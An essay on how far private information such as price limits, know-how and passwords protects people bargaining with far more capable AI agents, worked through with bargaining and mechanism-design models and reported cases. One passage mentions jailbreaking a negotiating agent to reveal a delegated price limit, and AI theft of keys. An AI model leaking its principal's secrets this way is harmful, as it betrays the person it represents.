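# Private information as human bargaining power against far more capable AI agents

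## What gives a weaker party bargaining power, and where do secrets come in?

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a share of what a deal creates. It depends on how much each side needs the other, what each could do without a deal, how long each can wait, and what each knows that the other cannot observe, called private information. People now bargain with and through AI agents, programs that search, negotiate and pay on someone's behalf. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your pay"), relayed a report that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was consulting law firms about how an agent should represent a client in negotiations over prices, customer-service disputes or pay. If agents come to reason far better than any person, a person's secrets might be one of the few advantages left, and it is not obvious how much they would be worth.

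In February 2026 Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, spent two days trying to sell his labour to AI agents and earned nothing. He signed up with RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical errands. The site had opened that month, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The default rate was $50 an hour. Rogers asked for $20, heard nothing all afternoon and cut his rate to $5, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*. No agent approached him at that price either, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, so he began applying for tasks. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Another job, putting up flyers for 50 cents each, fell through because the flyers were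 not ready.

The lowest pay Rogers would have accepted was a secret all along. The secret didn't help him while no agent wanted to hire him, but it could have helped once Adi started sending messages.

### Splitting the surplus

Suppose Rogers would have carried the flowers for as little as $30 and the startup would have paid as much as $150 (both figures are invented). These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would still accept. The delivery would then have created a surplus of $120, which is how much better off the two would have been in total than without a deal. At a price of $110, Rogers would have gained $80 of the surplus and the startup $40. His bargaining power, measured by his share of the surplus, would have been two thirds.

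A party's share of a deal depends heavily on its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if no deal is made. In a second example, an AI agent that runs a building-maintenance business can earn 60 a year (in thousands of dollars) working alone from manuals and sensor readings. A technician who has looked after the same buildings for years can earn 10 alone from odd jobs. Together they would earn 100, so the surplus over their disagreement payoffs is 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the standard benchmark for two parties, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. The AI gets 60 + 15 = 75 and the technician gets 10 + 15 = 25.

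The mathematician John Nash derived this solution in 1950 from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other settlement could make one party better off without making the other worse off. Two parties in identical positions gain the same amount. The settlement doesn't depend on the units in which each side counts its gains, and it doesn't change if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed. Only the division that maximizes the product of the two gains meets all four conditions. If the technician gains g, the AI gains 30 − g, and g(30 − g) is largest at g = 15.

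Now let the AI improve until it can earn 90 without the technician, while the joint total stays at 100. The surplus is 100 − 90 − 10 = 0, and the technician gets 10, no more than the odd jobs would have paid. The technician has not become any worse at the work. Write V for what the two make together, and d_A and d_H for the disagreement payoffs of the AI and the human. The human then receives

d_H + (V − d_A − d_H)/2 = (V − d_A + d_H)/2.

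The human loses 50 cents for each additional dollar the AI learns to make alone, and gains 50 cents for each dollar added to what they could get without a deal.

The even split is an assumption, and a doubtful one when one side negotiates much better than the other. A common extension gives the human some other fraction of the surplus. With a tenth, the technician in the original case would get 10 + 3 = 13. The fraction depends partly on patience. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and delay shrinks the value of a deal to each of them. If each round of delay reduces that value by 1% for the AI and 10% for the human, and the AI makes the first offer, the AI's fraction is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 92%. The AI gets this larger share because the human is less patient, not because it has discovered a secret.

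In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to greatly reduce the costs of using markets, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs do much to determine how people organise firms. Agents need computing power rather than a person's time, so they can open talks early, hold many at once and keep them going. An agent could start haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. But they add that "efficiency improvements do not determine the distribution of rents", that is, who gets the gains. Firms may use what they learn about customers to set personal prices, and customers' agents may hold information back to get better ones. Many economists once expected the Internet to wipe out price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.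 A footnote excludes AI that surpasses people in every dimension. The chapter therefore covers agents that are cheap and tireless, which is a smaller advantage than being far cleverer than the other party.

### Being needed, and being one of many

The Nash solution, as used above, covers two parties. With more, economists often turn to the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. Take a case where the AI and the technician make nothing apart and 100 together. Whoever arrives first adds nothing, and whoever arrives second adds 100. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 50. (For the earlier case the Shapley value gives 75 and 25, the same as Nash.)

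If a second technician knows the same buildings, the AI needs only one of the two. The three parties can arrive in six orders. The AI adds 100 whenever at least one technician is already there, which happens in four of the six orders, so its average is 66.7. A given technician adds 100 only when the AI comes first and that technician second, which happens in one of the six, so each technician's average is 16.7. Each technician knows as much as before, but the payoff has dropped from 50 to 16.7 because a substitute exists. With ten interchangeable technicians, the AI gets 90.9 and each technician gets 0.9. If two AI agents compete for one technician instead, the technician gets 66.7.

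If anything, the Shapley value overstates what people with substitutes can get. It is a rule for crediting contributions, and nothing obliges an AI agent to pay by it. If one technician holds out for 16.7, the other can offer to do the job for 10, and the undercutting can continue until neither gains anything. They can avoid this only if they agree not to compete, or if they differ in some way that affects which of them the AI chooses.

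The competition is easy to see on RentAHuman, where agents search for people by skill, location and price. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups, by the platform's own count. Competition does not fully explain Rogers's two days, though. Every task he found was advertising for AI startups, so there may have been little real demand for anybody. Freelance hiring offers firmer evidence. UCLA Anderson Review describes research that compared hiring before and after ChatGPT became a useful tool at work. Demand for freelancers in fields exposed to AI fell 7%. Relative to unexposed fields, credentials, ratings and self-presentation became about 7.8% less important in predicting who got hired in the jobs most open to replacement, and price became about 1.1% more important. The shift in price is small, but it is in the direction one would expect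 when clients have more substitutes.

Pay can also hold up for reasons other than scarcity. Fortune (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs, which set up the shop, formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company and employment law set a minimum for their wages, no matter how many other applicants Luna might have found.

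### Three kinds of secret

Private information is anything that one party knows or can use and the other cannot observe. This definition covers things that affect a negotiation in quite different ways, and the technician may hold three of them.

One secret is the technician's limit, which is that they would work for anything above 10. This fact adds nothing to what the two can earn together, and it has value only while the AI does not know it. An agent that knew the limit could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just above 10 and keep nearly all the surplus. An agent that thought the limit might be 20 might offer 20 to be safe, and the technician would gain the difference, which economists call an information rent.

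The technician also has know-how and local data, such as which gauge sticks, which valve an earlier contractor fitted backwards, and which tenant never reports a leak. This knowledge is part of the reason the two can earn 100 together. The AI may know that the technician has it and still have to pay for it. But the technician can lose this advantage if the repairs go into a log and someone trains a model on the log. The knowledge is then codified, meaning that it exists as data or model weights that others can copy and own. The joint total stays at 100, but the AI's solo earnings rise from 60 towards 90, and the technician's payoff falls from 25 towards 10.

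The technician also holds the password to the buildings' control system. This is a key, meaning a secret string or credential that unlocks an asset or system. It contains no knowledge of boilers, but its holder could be replaceable in every other respect and still be needed. The AI gains nothing from knowing exactly what the key opens. Several people can also each hold part of a key, so that none of them can give it away alone. But bargaining power also depends on who has a legal right to the key. If the law entitles the buildings' owner to demand the password, the technician is only looking after it for the owner.

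Stronger parties can use secrecy too. Shahidi and colleagues note that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, which kept sellers from raising their prices for a rich buyer. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, cites research on 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a dynamic pricing algorithm in 2023, its share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%, while drivers' hourly earnings, after inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. Its system has access to both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, while the passenger and the driver each see only their own amount.

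### Four ways of being more capable

"Far more capable" needs the same unpacking, since an AI can outdo a person in ways that threaten different secrets.

A far more capable AI agent may be better at inferring what people do not tell it. This most threatens the secret limit on what a person will accept, which loses its value once the other side works it out. Shahidi and colleagues warn that late-night browsing or vitamin purchases could suggest a pregnancy and lead to a lower salary offer, though they do not document a case. Know-how is also exposed wherever the work leaves records that an agent can learn from. But a long random key has no pattern to infer, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the system around it.

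A more capable agent may choose better strategies, such as when to open, what to ask and how long to hold out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in several parallel versions of one market. The same seller's broken bike went to the same buyer for $38 when a smaller model sold it and $65 when a larger one did. Across items that sold more than once, the larger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against an average price of about $20. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Because AI agents were trading with each other for small sums among colleagues, the figures do not measure what a person would lose to a far stronger negotiator, but they show that the price of the same object can depend on the negotiator's skill. Better strategy can therefore reduce what a person earns from any of the three secrets.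 The limit is the most exposed because it is useful only in haggling.

An agent can also look for substitutes, which most weakens the bargaining power that comes from know-how. If it finds a second technician, or a dataset that does the same job, it doesn't need to extract anything from the first technician. A substitute also makes a secret limit irrelevant, as Rogers found at $5 an hour. A key is harder to replace, because another person's password will not open the same system, but an agent may be able to do without the system.

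Finally, an AI, or whoever controls it, may take what it wants by force or theft. Keys are the obvious target because a stolen key works as well for the thief as for the owner. Recorded data can also be taken. Shahidi and colleagues note that developers scraped much of the creative work behind today's models without permission, and that removing it from a trained model is technically difficult. A price limit can be stolen once a person has told it to a delegate, an AI agent that negotiates for them. Anthropic lists jailbreaking, which here means tricking an agent into revealing what it should keep to itself, among the risks of markets that use such agents. Know-how that exists only in someone's head and hands is harder to steal, but a threat can reduce what its holder gets for it. Suppose the AI's owner can lower the technician's disagreement payoff by 30, from 10 to −20. The Nash split then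 gives the technician (100 − 60 − 20)/2 = 10 instead of 25, even if the technician reveals no secrets and the threat is never carried out.

### A question about shares

A person probably cannot outwit a much cleverer machine, but the technician did not need to do so to get 25. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, it earns 600 alone and 1,000 with the technician, who can still make only 10 elsewhere. The surplus is then 390, and an even split gives the technician 205. What a person gets depends on how much more the AI can earn with them than without them, and on how much of the resulting surplus they can secure. Manchon observes that public debate has focused far more on how much value AI will add than on how people will divide it. A secret's practical value to its holder is the share of the surplus it brings in beyond what they would have got anyway from being needed, from having somewhere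 else to go, or from a rule that someone else enforces.

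## How much is a secret price limit worth?

A price limit is the easiest of the three kinds of secret to put a number on. Suppose a person is selling a used camera to an AI agent. Giving up the camera would cost the seller somewhere between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and only the seller knows the amount. The camera is worth 100 to the agent, and the seller knows this. Without a deal, neither side gains anything. A sale creates a surplus of 100 minus the seller's cost, or 50 on average.

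Suppose the agent makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price p. The seller accepts if the cost is below p, which happens with probability p/100, and the agent then gains 100 − p. The agent's average gain is p(100 − p)/100, which is largest at p = 50. Half of all sellers accept that price, so the agent averages 25. A seller with a cost of 10 gains 40, a seller with a cost of 45 gains 5, and a seller with a cost of 70 refuses and gains nothing. Across all possible costs, the human seller averages 12.5. The remaining 12.5 is lost because the half of sellers with costs above 50 refuse trades that would have produced an average surplus of 25.

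If the agent knew the human's cost, every sale would go through, and the agent would keep the whole 50 and the human would get 0. The human's 12.5 is therefore pure information rent, equal to a quarter of the available surplus. Secrecy costs the agent 25, of which half goes to the human and half is lost in missed sales.

If the human seller makes the final offer instead, and knows what the camera is worth to the agent, the seller asks for just under 100, the agent accepts, and the seller gains 50 on average. The secret makes no difference here, because an agent that knew the seller's exact cost would still have to choose between paying that price and going without the camera. Making the final offer brings this seller four times as much as the secret does, but the seller has to know the camera's value to the agent and convince the agent that no lower price will follow.

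### Why a cleverer buyer still pays the rent

Instead of making a single offer, a very capable agent could haggle for days, ask indirect questions, or propose a lottery in which the seller hands over the camera only if a coin lands heads. On average, none of these tactics beats a flat offer of 50, as long as the agent starts with the same beliefs about the cost and the seller responds sensibly.

The proof starts from the revelation principle, which *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains. A mediator could replace any form of haggling in which each side uses its best strategy given the other's. The mediator would ask the seller in confidence for the cost, work out what a seller with that cost would have done in the haggling, and carry out the result. The seller would have no reason to lie, because lying would mean following the strategy of a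 seller with some other cost, which the seller could have done in the original haggling and chose not to. Every form of haggling therefore has an equivalent in which honesty is the best strategy, so we can find the limits of what haggling can achieve by examining only the honest versions.

Honesty has a price, though. Compare a seller whose cost is 30 with one whose cost is 40. The first can always copy the second, and would then receive the same money with the same chance of a sale, while giving up 10 less whenever a sale went through. If the second sells with a probability of 0.6, the first must gain at least 6 more than the second, or copying would pay better than honesty. Repeating the comparison in tiny steps up to the top of the range gives the general formula:

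U(c) = U(100) + ∫ P(t) dt, with t running from c to 100.

U(c) is the average gain of a seller with cost c, and P(t) is the probability that a seller with cost t sells. The agent will keep U(100), the gain of the highest-cost seller, at zero. If the agent offers 50, P is 1 for costs up to 50 and 0 above that, so a seller with cost 20 gains 50 − 20 = 30, as before.

A low-cost seller thus earns rent only because the agent is willing to deal with sellers whose costs are higher. The agent can reduce that rent only by turning away more of those sellers, which loses their sales. After subtracting all the rents, the agent's gain under any scheme is at most the average of (100 − 2c) × P(c). A seller with cost c in effect costs the agent 2c, half to pay for the camera and half for the extra rent that every cheaper seller can now get. Buying is worthwhile while 2c is below 100, so the agent does best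 to buy from every seller with a cost below 50 and no one above. A flat offer of 50 achieves this.

So under the best scheme available to the AI, the human only has to compare two numbers. Extra intelligence helps the agent find the right offer, but a student could also work it out by hand. The rent depends on what the agent believes and on who sets the terms. If the agent wrongly believed the cost was between 50 and 100, it would offer 75, and a seller with a cost of 20 would gain 55 instead of 30. An agent that could correctly narrow the range would usually pay less. The proof also assumes that the seller plays well, so it doesn't apply to someone whom the agent persuades to reveal the cost, or to accept 15 for a camera that costs 20 to give up.

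### Buyers who come back with more

The offer of 50 works only if the seller believes it is final. If the seller refuses, the agent concludes that the seller's cost is between 50 and 100. The camera is still worth 100 to the agent, so its best second offer is 75, and it is free to make that offer. But a seller with a cost of 40 who expects the second offer will refuse 50 and wait. The agent then learns less from a refusal and has to open with a higher offer to get any acceptances.

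Ronald Coase described this trap in 1972 for a monopolist selling durable goods. Customers who expect price cuts wait, so a monopolist who can change prices often ends up selling at close to the lowest of its customers' price limits. Economists call this the Coase conjecture and later proved several versions of it. In the reverse case, a buyer who doesn't know a seller's cost ends up offering close to the highest cost the seller could have.

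*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) works through the mirror image of the camera sale. With interest at 10% a year and one offer a week, the seller opens at 4.2% of the highest value the customer could have. In the camera sale, the agent would correspondingly open at 95.8 and raise its offers from there. With daily offers, it would open at about 98.4. Although the human's secret is the same as before, on the weekly schedule the agent's average gain is about 2 instead of 25, and the human's is about 47 instead of 12.5.

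Making offers faster hurts the agent. By the same formula, an agent that can make one offer a second opens at about 99.99. Slowness would partly commit it to its price, but because it can reconsider at every moment, it must convince the seller that it won't.

According to Ausubel and colleagues, if the two sides take turns making offers with little time in between, the party with the secret does best to make no serious offer. Only a seller eager to settle would make one, so a serious counteroffer from the human would reveal a low cost, which the agent would use against them in the next round. Keeping quiet brings a better offer from the agent. In the uniform example, with 10% interest, this holds whenever the gap between offers is shorter than 21 months.

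These results change if the agent minds delay less than the human does, because it can then recover part of its loss. They also assume that the seller judges each offer on its own merits and ignores earlier ones. When the surplus could be almost nothing, as in the camera sale, Ausubel and Deneckere found other equilibria in which the uninformed side keeps a substantial share. In these equilibria, the agent raises its offer slowly because any hurry would convince the seller that a much better price was coming. If the agent knew that the cost could not exceed 80, every sale would create a surplus of at least 20, and these equilibria would not exist. The agent's offers would then approach 80 almost immediately.

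A buyer can also avoid the trap by offering several versions of a deal at once. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) analyses a data broker that does not know how much a client values its data. If the broker can offer a complete menu of datasets and prices in each period, it earns as much as it would with full commitment, however patient the two sides are. The client's choice from the menu reveals what the broker would otherwise have to learn from a series of rejected offers. An AI agent hiring a person could copy this by pairing different amounts of work with different fees, but there is less to vary when the deal is for a single camera.

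### Do AI agents commit better than people?

Whether a secret limit is worth 12.5 or 47 therefore depends less on how well the agent reasons than on whether it can stick to an offer. Even a machine as simple as a vending machine can do that, and nobody haggles with it because it has no way to lower its price. Nick Szabo used the vending machine as his standard example of a "smart contract", a term he coined in the 1990s for an agreement that software executes automatically.

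Holden and Malani (2018) argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* that smart contracts recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter, can rule out renegotiation in a way that ordinary contracts and courts cannot. If so, an AI buyer could lock in its offer of 50 and publish the code. In practice, the owners of such software often keep the ability to change it. One count found that 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised-finance protocols, which are financial services that run on smart contracts, had "admin keys" that left the issuer in control. Owners have good reasons to keep these keys, including the need to fix bugs, respond to new kinds of attack and adapt to changes in the law.

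Even a contract that its owner can switch off may be enough. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, study a seller facing a customer whose valuation is either high or low. The seller can replace the contract in any period, yet earns more than the low valuation by a margin that does not vanish as offers become more frequent. The customer reports a valuation to the software, which does not pass it on to the seller. A customer who reports a high valuation has some chance of buying immediately at a discount. After that, the contract sells at the customer's full valuation, with the same probability in every period for both types, so the seller learns nothing more by watching. Switching the contract off would destroy the stored report, and the seller could then do no better than sell to everyone at the low price. Brzustowski and colleagues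 show that keeping the contract running is worth more, so the seller leaves it alone. The same reasoning should apply to an AI buyer facing a human with a secret cost, and the human would be worse off.

Most AI agents that people deal with today will not have a contract of this kind. An agent may have firm instructions never to pay more than 50, but its owner can change them or send a second agent with different ones, and the seller cannot check. A large buyer has another reason to hold firm: if it raises its offer to one seller, thousands of others may learn to wait for a better offer. But this applies as much to a supermarket chain as to an AI. Software can make commitments easier to make and verify, but agents that replan after every refusal are worse at committing than a shop with printed price tags.

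Refusing the first offer is then a gamble. A seller with a cost of 40 gains 10 by accepting 50, and would gain 35 if the agent later offered 75. Leaving aside any loss from delay, refusing has the higher expected gain if the chance of that second offer is above about 29%. Someone who needs the money this week may have to accept 50 anyway.

### When both sides have secrets

So far the seller has known exactly what the camera is worth to the agent. In that case a price of 100 would get every camera sold, so sales are missed because the agent pursues a bigger share. When both sides have secrets, any bargaining rules will miss some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this for cases where the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and could each fall anywhere within overlapping ranges, both sides may walk away, and no outsider contributes money.

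The reason is again that each side must be paid to be honest. For every worthwhile trade to happen, the rules would in effect have to give the entire surplus to the seller, to stop them from exaggerating the cost, and the same amount to the buyer, to stop them from understating the value. The trade produces only enough surplus for one of them. Suppose the value to the agent is now also uniform between 0 and 100, and only the agent knows it. Trading whenever the value exceeds the cost would create an average surplus of 16.7, and an outsider would have to contribute another 16.7 on average.

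The theorem needs values that can fall anywhere in the range. If the cost is always either 1 or 4 and the value is always either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The waste also shrinks quickly as more people join the market, roughly in proportion to 1/m² with m buyers and m sellers. But the added competition also removes most of what anyone can gain by misstating a limit.

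When both parties' values are uniformly distributed, a simple game can produce as much surplus on average as any set of bargaining rules. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a double auction in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In the best equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 25, and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 8.3. A seller with a cost of 30 therefore asks for 45. A buyer with a value of 60 bids 48.3, and they trade at about 46.7. A buyer with a value of 50 bids only 41.7, so they don't trade, although selling the camera would have created a surplus of 20.

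Trade happens only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, a quarter of the range. The two sides realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. Even this requires them to accept the result when the auction ends without a trade. In 7 cases out of 32, the sealed prices reveal that a small surplus was available, but the rules still forbid the trade. An AI agent would then have a reason to propose another round, and a human who expected one would ask for more in the first.

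The averages below show how the rules affect the split in the camera sale when both values are secret and uniformly distributed. They are rounded and out of a possible 16.7.

| Rules | Human gets | AI gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes a final offer | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Human makes a final offer | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Double auction, both sides bid strategically | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Double auction, human asks for the true cost | 3.7 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
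| Fixed price of 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

The fourth row is the most worrying for a person facing a much better strategist. If the human writes down the true cost, the agent's best reply is to bid two thirds of its own value. More cameras are then sold than under any other rules in the table, but the human gets about half as much as a skilled bidder would. The double auction rewards people who can calculate how far to shade their price, which requires guessing what the other side will do.

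An AI may also be the intermediary between two people. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyzed a broker through whom a buyer and a seller must trade. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are uniformly distributed over the same range, the broker profits most by allowing a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least half the range. On average, the broker then gets 4.2 and each of the two people gets 2.1, while half of the possible surplus is lost. The broker can do this without knowing either person's secret.

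### What a fixed price protects

A fixed price removes the need to guess. If an outside party or a settled custom sets the price at 50, a seller should accept whenever their cost is below 50 and refuse otherwise. That is the right decision whatever the AI believes, intends or can calculate, so a weak reasoner does exactly as well as a brilliant one. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) contrasts this with the best possible scheme, in which each side needs correct beliefs about the other, including about the other's beliefs.

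This safety moderately reduces the gains. Kang and Vondrák calculate that when values are uniformly distributed, a fixed price of 50 realises 75% of the possible gains, about 9 percentage points less than the best scheme. When both sides' values follow the same distribution, whatever its shape, the best fixed price is the average value, which secures at least half of the possible gains.

A fixed price also makes no use of what the parties could have revealed about their cost and value. If the seller's cost is 10 and the buyer's value is 40, a price fixed at 50 prevents a sale, although any price between 10 and 40 would have suited both. A seller who is the better negotiator loses the chance to profit from that skill, but a seller facing a far more capable agent loses little.

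Who chooses the price matters far more. In the original example, the camera is certainly worth 100 to the agent. If the agent sets the price, it picks 50, which is the same as its take-it-or-leave-it offer. If someone else sets it at 75, the human gains 28.1 on average, the agent gains 18.8, and missed sales cost only 3.1. The human's gain more than doubles, even though the human's secret and the agent's abilities are the same. Rules that make honesty always safe therefore protect people only if someone can make the stronger side use them.

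### What people do with a secret in the laboratory

Real bargainers do not calculate equilibria, so the theory needs to be tested against how people behave. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher had pairs of people divide a sum of money whose size only one of them knew (*An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, 1991). The theory did much to explain when the pairs failed to agree, although people differed considerably in their generosity and willingness to take risks.

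Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, ran a faster version with 110 people at two Californian universities. In each of 120 rounds, the computer paired strangers and drew a whole-dollar sum from $1 to $6, with each amount equally likely. Only one player saw the sum. The two then had ten seconds to agree on the other player's payment by moving markers on a screen, and if they failed, both got nothing. The informed player was in the same position as the camera seller. A player who sees only $2 on the table can give up very little, like a seller with a high cost, and neither can prove it.

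The pairs reached a deal in 61% of rounds. In those deals, the informed player averaged $2.01 and the uninformed player $1.49. The advantage came entirely from the larger sums. With $6 to divide, informed players kept $3.87 on average, and the most common payment to the other side was $2, half of $4. Many informed players successfully behaved as if the sum were smaller than it was, which is how the theory explains the rent.

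When there was only $1 to divide, the secret put informed players at a disadvantage. They kept just 37 cents on average when they reached a deal, and 58% of the $1 rounds ended without one. The uninformed player could not tell whether a partner had little to divide or was only pretending to, and often held out for more than the partner could give. As the theory predicts, deals became more common as the sum grew. But 19% of rounds still failed at $6, where efficient bargaining would have produced a deal every time.

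Counting failed rounds as zero, informed players earned about $1.39 a round and uninformed players about $0.98, so the secret was worth about 40 cents a round relative to the other player. Pairs lost nearly three times as much by failing to agree, $1.13 of an average $3.50. Camerer and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where both sides had secrets, people who could talk face to face or exchange messages failed less often than theory predicts. In this experiment, players bargained by moving markers for ten seconds, which left no room for conversation.

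If uninformed players could have made a single final demand, their best choice would have been $3 or $4. If their partners had accepted any demand up to the sum on the table, they would have averaged $2 a round, about twice what uninformed players actually earned. Informed players would have averaged at most $1. But the rules didn't let anyone make a demand final, and uninformed players lowered their demands as time ran out. More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds.

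## What happens when the AI can infer the secret?

So far, the agent buying the camera has known only that the seller's cost is between 0 and 100. A capable agent would look for clues, such as how often the seller posts photographs and what they have sold before. Suppose these clues narrow the cost to a band 10 wide, such as 20 to 30. The agent then offers 30, and every seller in the band accepts. Offering the top of the band is best in every band except the highest, 90 to 100, where the agent does better to offer 95 and lose half of the sales.

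Sellers gain 5 on average in nine of the ten bands and 1.25 in the highest, or about 4.6 overall, down from 12.5. But 95% of them now sell, compared with half before. The table shows how the split changes as the agent's knowledge improves, if it still makes a single final offer. The figures are rounded averages out of a possible 50.

| What the agent knows about the cost | Human gets | AI gets | Lost |
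|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between 0 and 100 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Which half of the range it is in | 15.6 | 31.3 | 3.1 |
| A band 25 wide | 10.2 | 39.1 | 0.8 |
| A band 10 wide | 4.6 | 45.3 | 0.1 |
| A band 1 wide | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| The exact cost | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The total rises and the human's share falls because the agent can now make different offers to different sellers. Without clues, the agent would rather lose a seller with a cost of 75 than offer 75 to everyone, including those who would have taken 15. Once it can tell these sellers apart, it offers 80 to the seller with a cost of 75 and 20 to the seller with a cost of 15, and both accept. Sellers with costs between 50 and 95 gain because they can now sell at a profit. Those between 40 and 50 still get 50, and those below 40 get less than before. More sellers gain than lose (45% against 40%), but the losses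 are much larger. For example, a seller with a cost of 5 used to gain 45 and now gains 5.

A little inference can even help the human side. An agent that knows only which half of the range the cost is in still offers 50 if the cost is in the lower half, but offers 75 if it is in the upper half. In 2015 Bergemann, Brooks and Morris worked out how information about customers can affect the split of gains between them and a seller, and *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) restates their result. Almost any split is possible, depending on how the information sorts customers into groups, as long as the side setting the price earns at least what it would have earned without the information. For the camera, the human's average gain could be anywhere from 0 to 25.

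To see why the range is so wide, suppose half the sellers in a group have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 50. The agent averages a profit of 50 per seller whether it offers everyone 50 or offers almost nothing and buys only from the low-cost half. The low-cost sellers gain 50 in the first case and almost nothing in the second, so their gain depends on how the agent breaks the tie. But an AI agent sorts the sellers into groups itself, and it has no reason to stop at groupings that benefit them.

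Knowing the band also protects the agent from the problem that Coase described. An agent that could not stick to its offers ended up paying close to the highest possible cost, which left the human a gain of about 47. If the agent knows that the cost is between 20 and 30, it pays at most 30, and even a seller who can wait forever gains only about 5 on average.

Even if every wrong guess loses the sale, the agent does better with the offers above than with a flat offer of 50, as long as it picks the right band more than about 55% of the time.

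### Betting on what the neighbour says

Even without clues about a particular seller, an agent can sometimes take the whole rent if several sellers know something about one another. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) worked out when an auctioneer can earn as much as if they knew exactly what each bidder would pay. The same idea applies when an agent is buying cameras.

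Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, each have a camera worth 100 to the agent. Each has a cost of either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and knows only their own. Their costs are correlated and match 80% of the time. If the agent doesn't use this correlation, it does best to offer each of them 40, for a gain of 60 per camera. An offer of 20 would be accepted only half the time, for an average gain of 40. A seller with a cost of 20 therefore keeps a rent of 20, and the average rent per seller is 10.

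The agent can instead ask both neighbours for their costs and pay each the amount reported. Anyone who reports 40 must also accept a side bet, winning 10 if the other neighbour also reports 40 and losing 40 if the other reports 20. They therefore receive either 50 or nothing in total.

If Ana's cost is 40, Ben's probably is too. Her bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so on average she covers her cost. If her cost is 20, reporting 40 would earn her an extra 20, but Ben's cost is then probably 20 as well, so the bet is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30. Lying would leave her 10 worse off than telling the truth. As long as each expects the other to be honest, both report truthfully and sell, and neither gains on average. The agent makes the entire surplus of 70 per camera.

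Ana's secret doesn't protect her here because her cost also tells her something about Ben's. According to *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), the scheme works when no seller's beliefs about the others are a weighted average of the beliefs that sellers with different costs would hold. With a limited number of possible costs, almost every pattern of correlation meets this condition. This puzzles economists because it suggests that "private information often has no value to agents". In practice, the scheme requires several conditions that often don't hold.

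First, people must not mind risk. An honest seller with a cost of 40 hands over the camera for nothing one time in five, and many people would want extra money to accept that gamble. The penalties may also have to be huge. If the neighbours' costs matched only 51% of the time, the smallest bet that would keep Ana honest would pay her 490 or cost her 510, when the camera is worth 100.

A right to back out after seeing the final payment would ruin the scheme. Every seller who reported 40 would have to receive at least 40, so one with a cost of 20 could again gain 20 by reporting 40. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites an earlier proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability (a cap on their losses).

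The agent and the sellers must also agree about the odds. If Ana thought that costs matched 70% of the time, she would expect to lose 5 by honestly reporting 40, so she would refuse to take part. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that an auctioneer can use a fairly small number of samples instead of knowing the exact odds, but the bidders still need to know them. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) traces full extraction to what economists assume about the range of possible beliefs. If a seller with a cost of 20 and a seller with a cost of 40 have the same beliefs about their neighbours' costs, no bet can separate them.

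Finally, the sellers must not collude. If Ana and Ben both have a cost of 20 and agree to report 40, each receives 50 and gains 30, more than they would have gained without the scheme. They may not even need to talk, because if Ana expects Ben to report 40 whatever his cost, her best reply is to do the same. A rival buyer offering a flat 40 would also attract every seller with a cost of 20. The theorem therefore poorly predicts how an AI would buy a camera, but it shows that when sellers' costs are correlated, secrecy alone does not guarantee a seller any gain.

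### What other people give away

An agent can exploit the same correlation much more simply if Ben tells it his cost. If he says 20, the agent estimates an 80% chance that Ana's cost is also 20. Offering her 20 earns 0.8 × 80 = 64 on average, while offering 40 earns 60, so the agent cuts its offer to 20. If Ben says 40, it keeps offering her 40.

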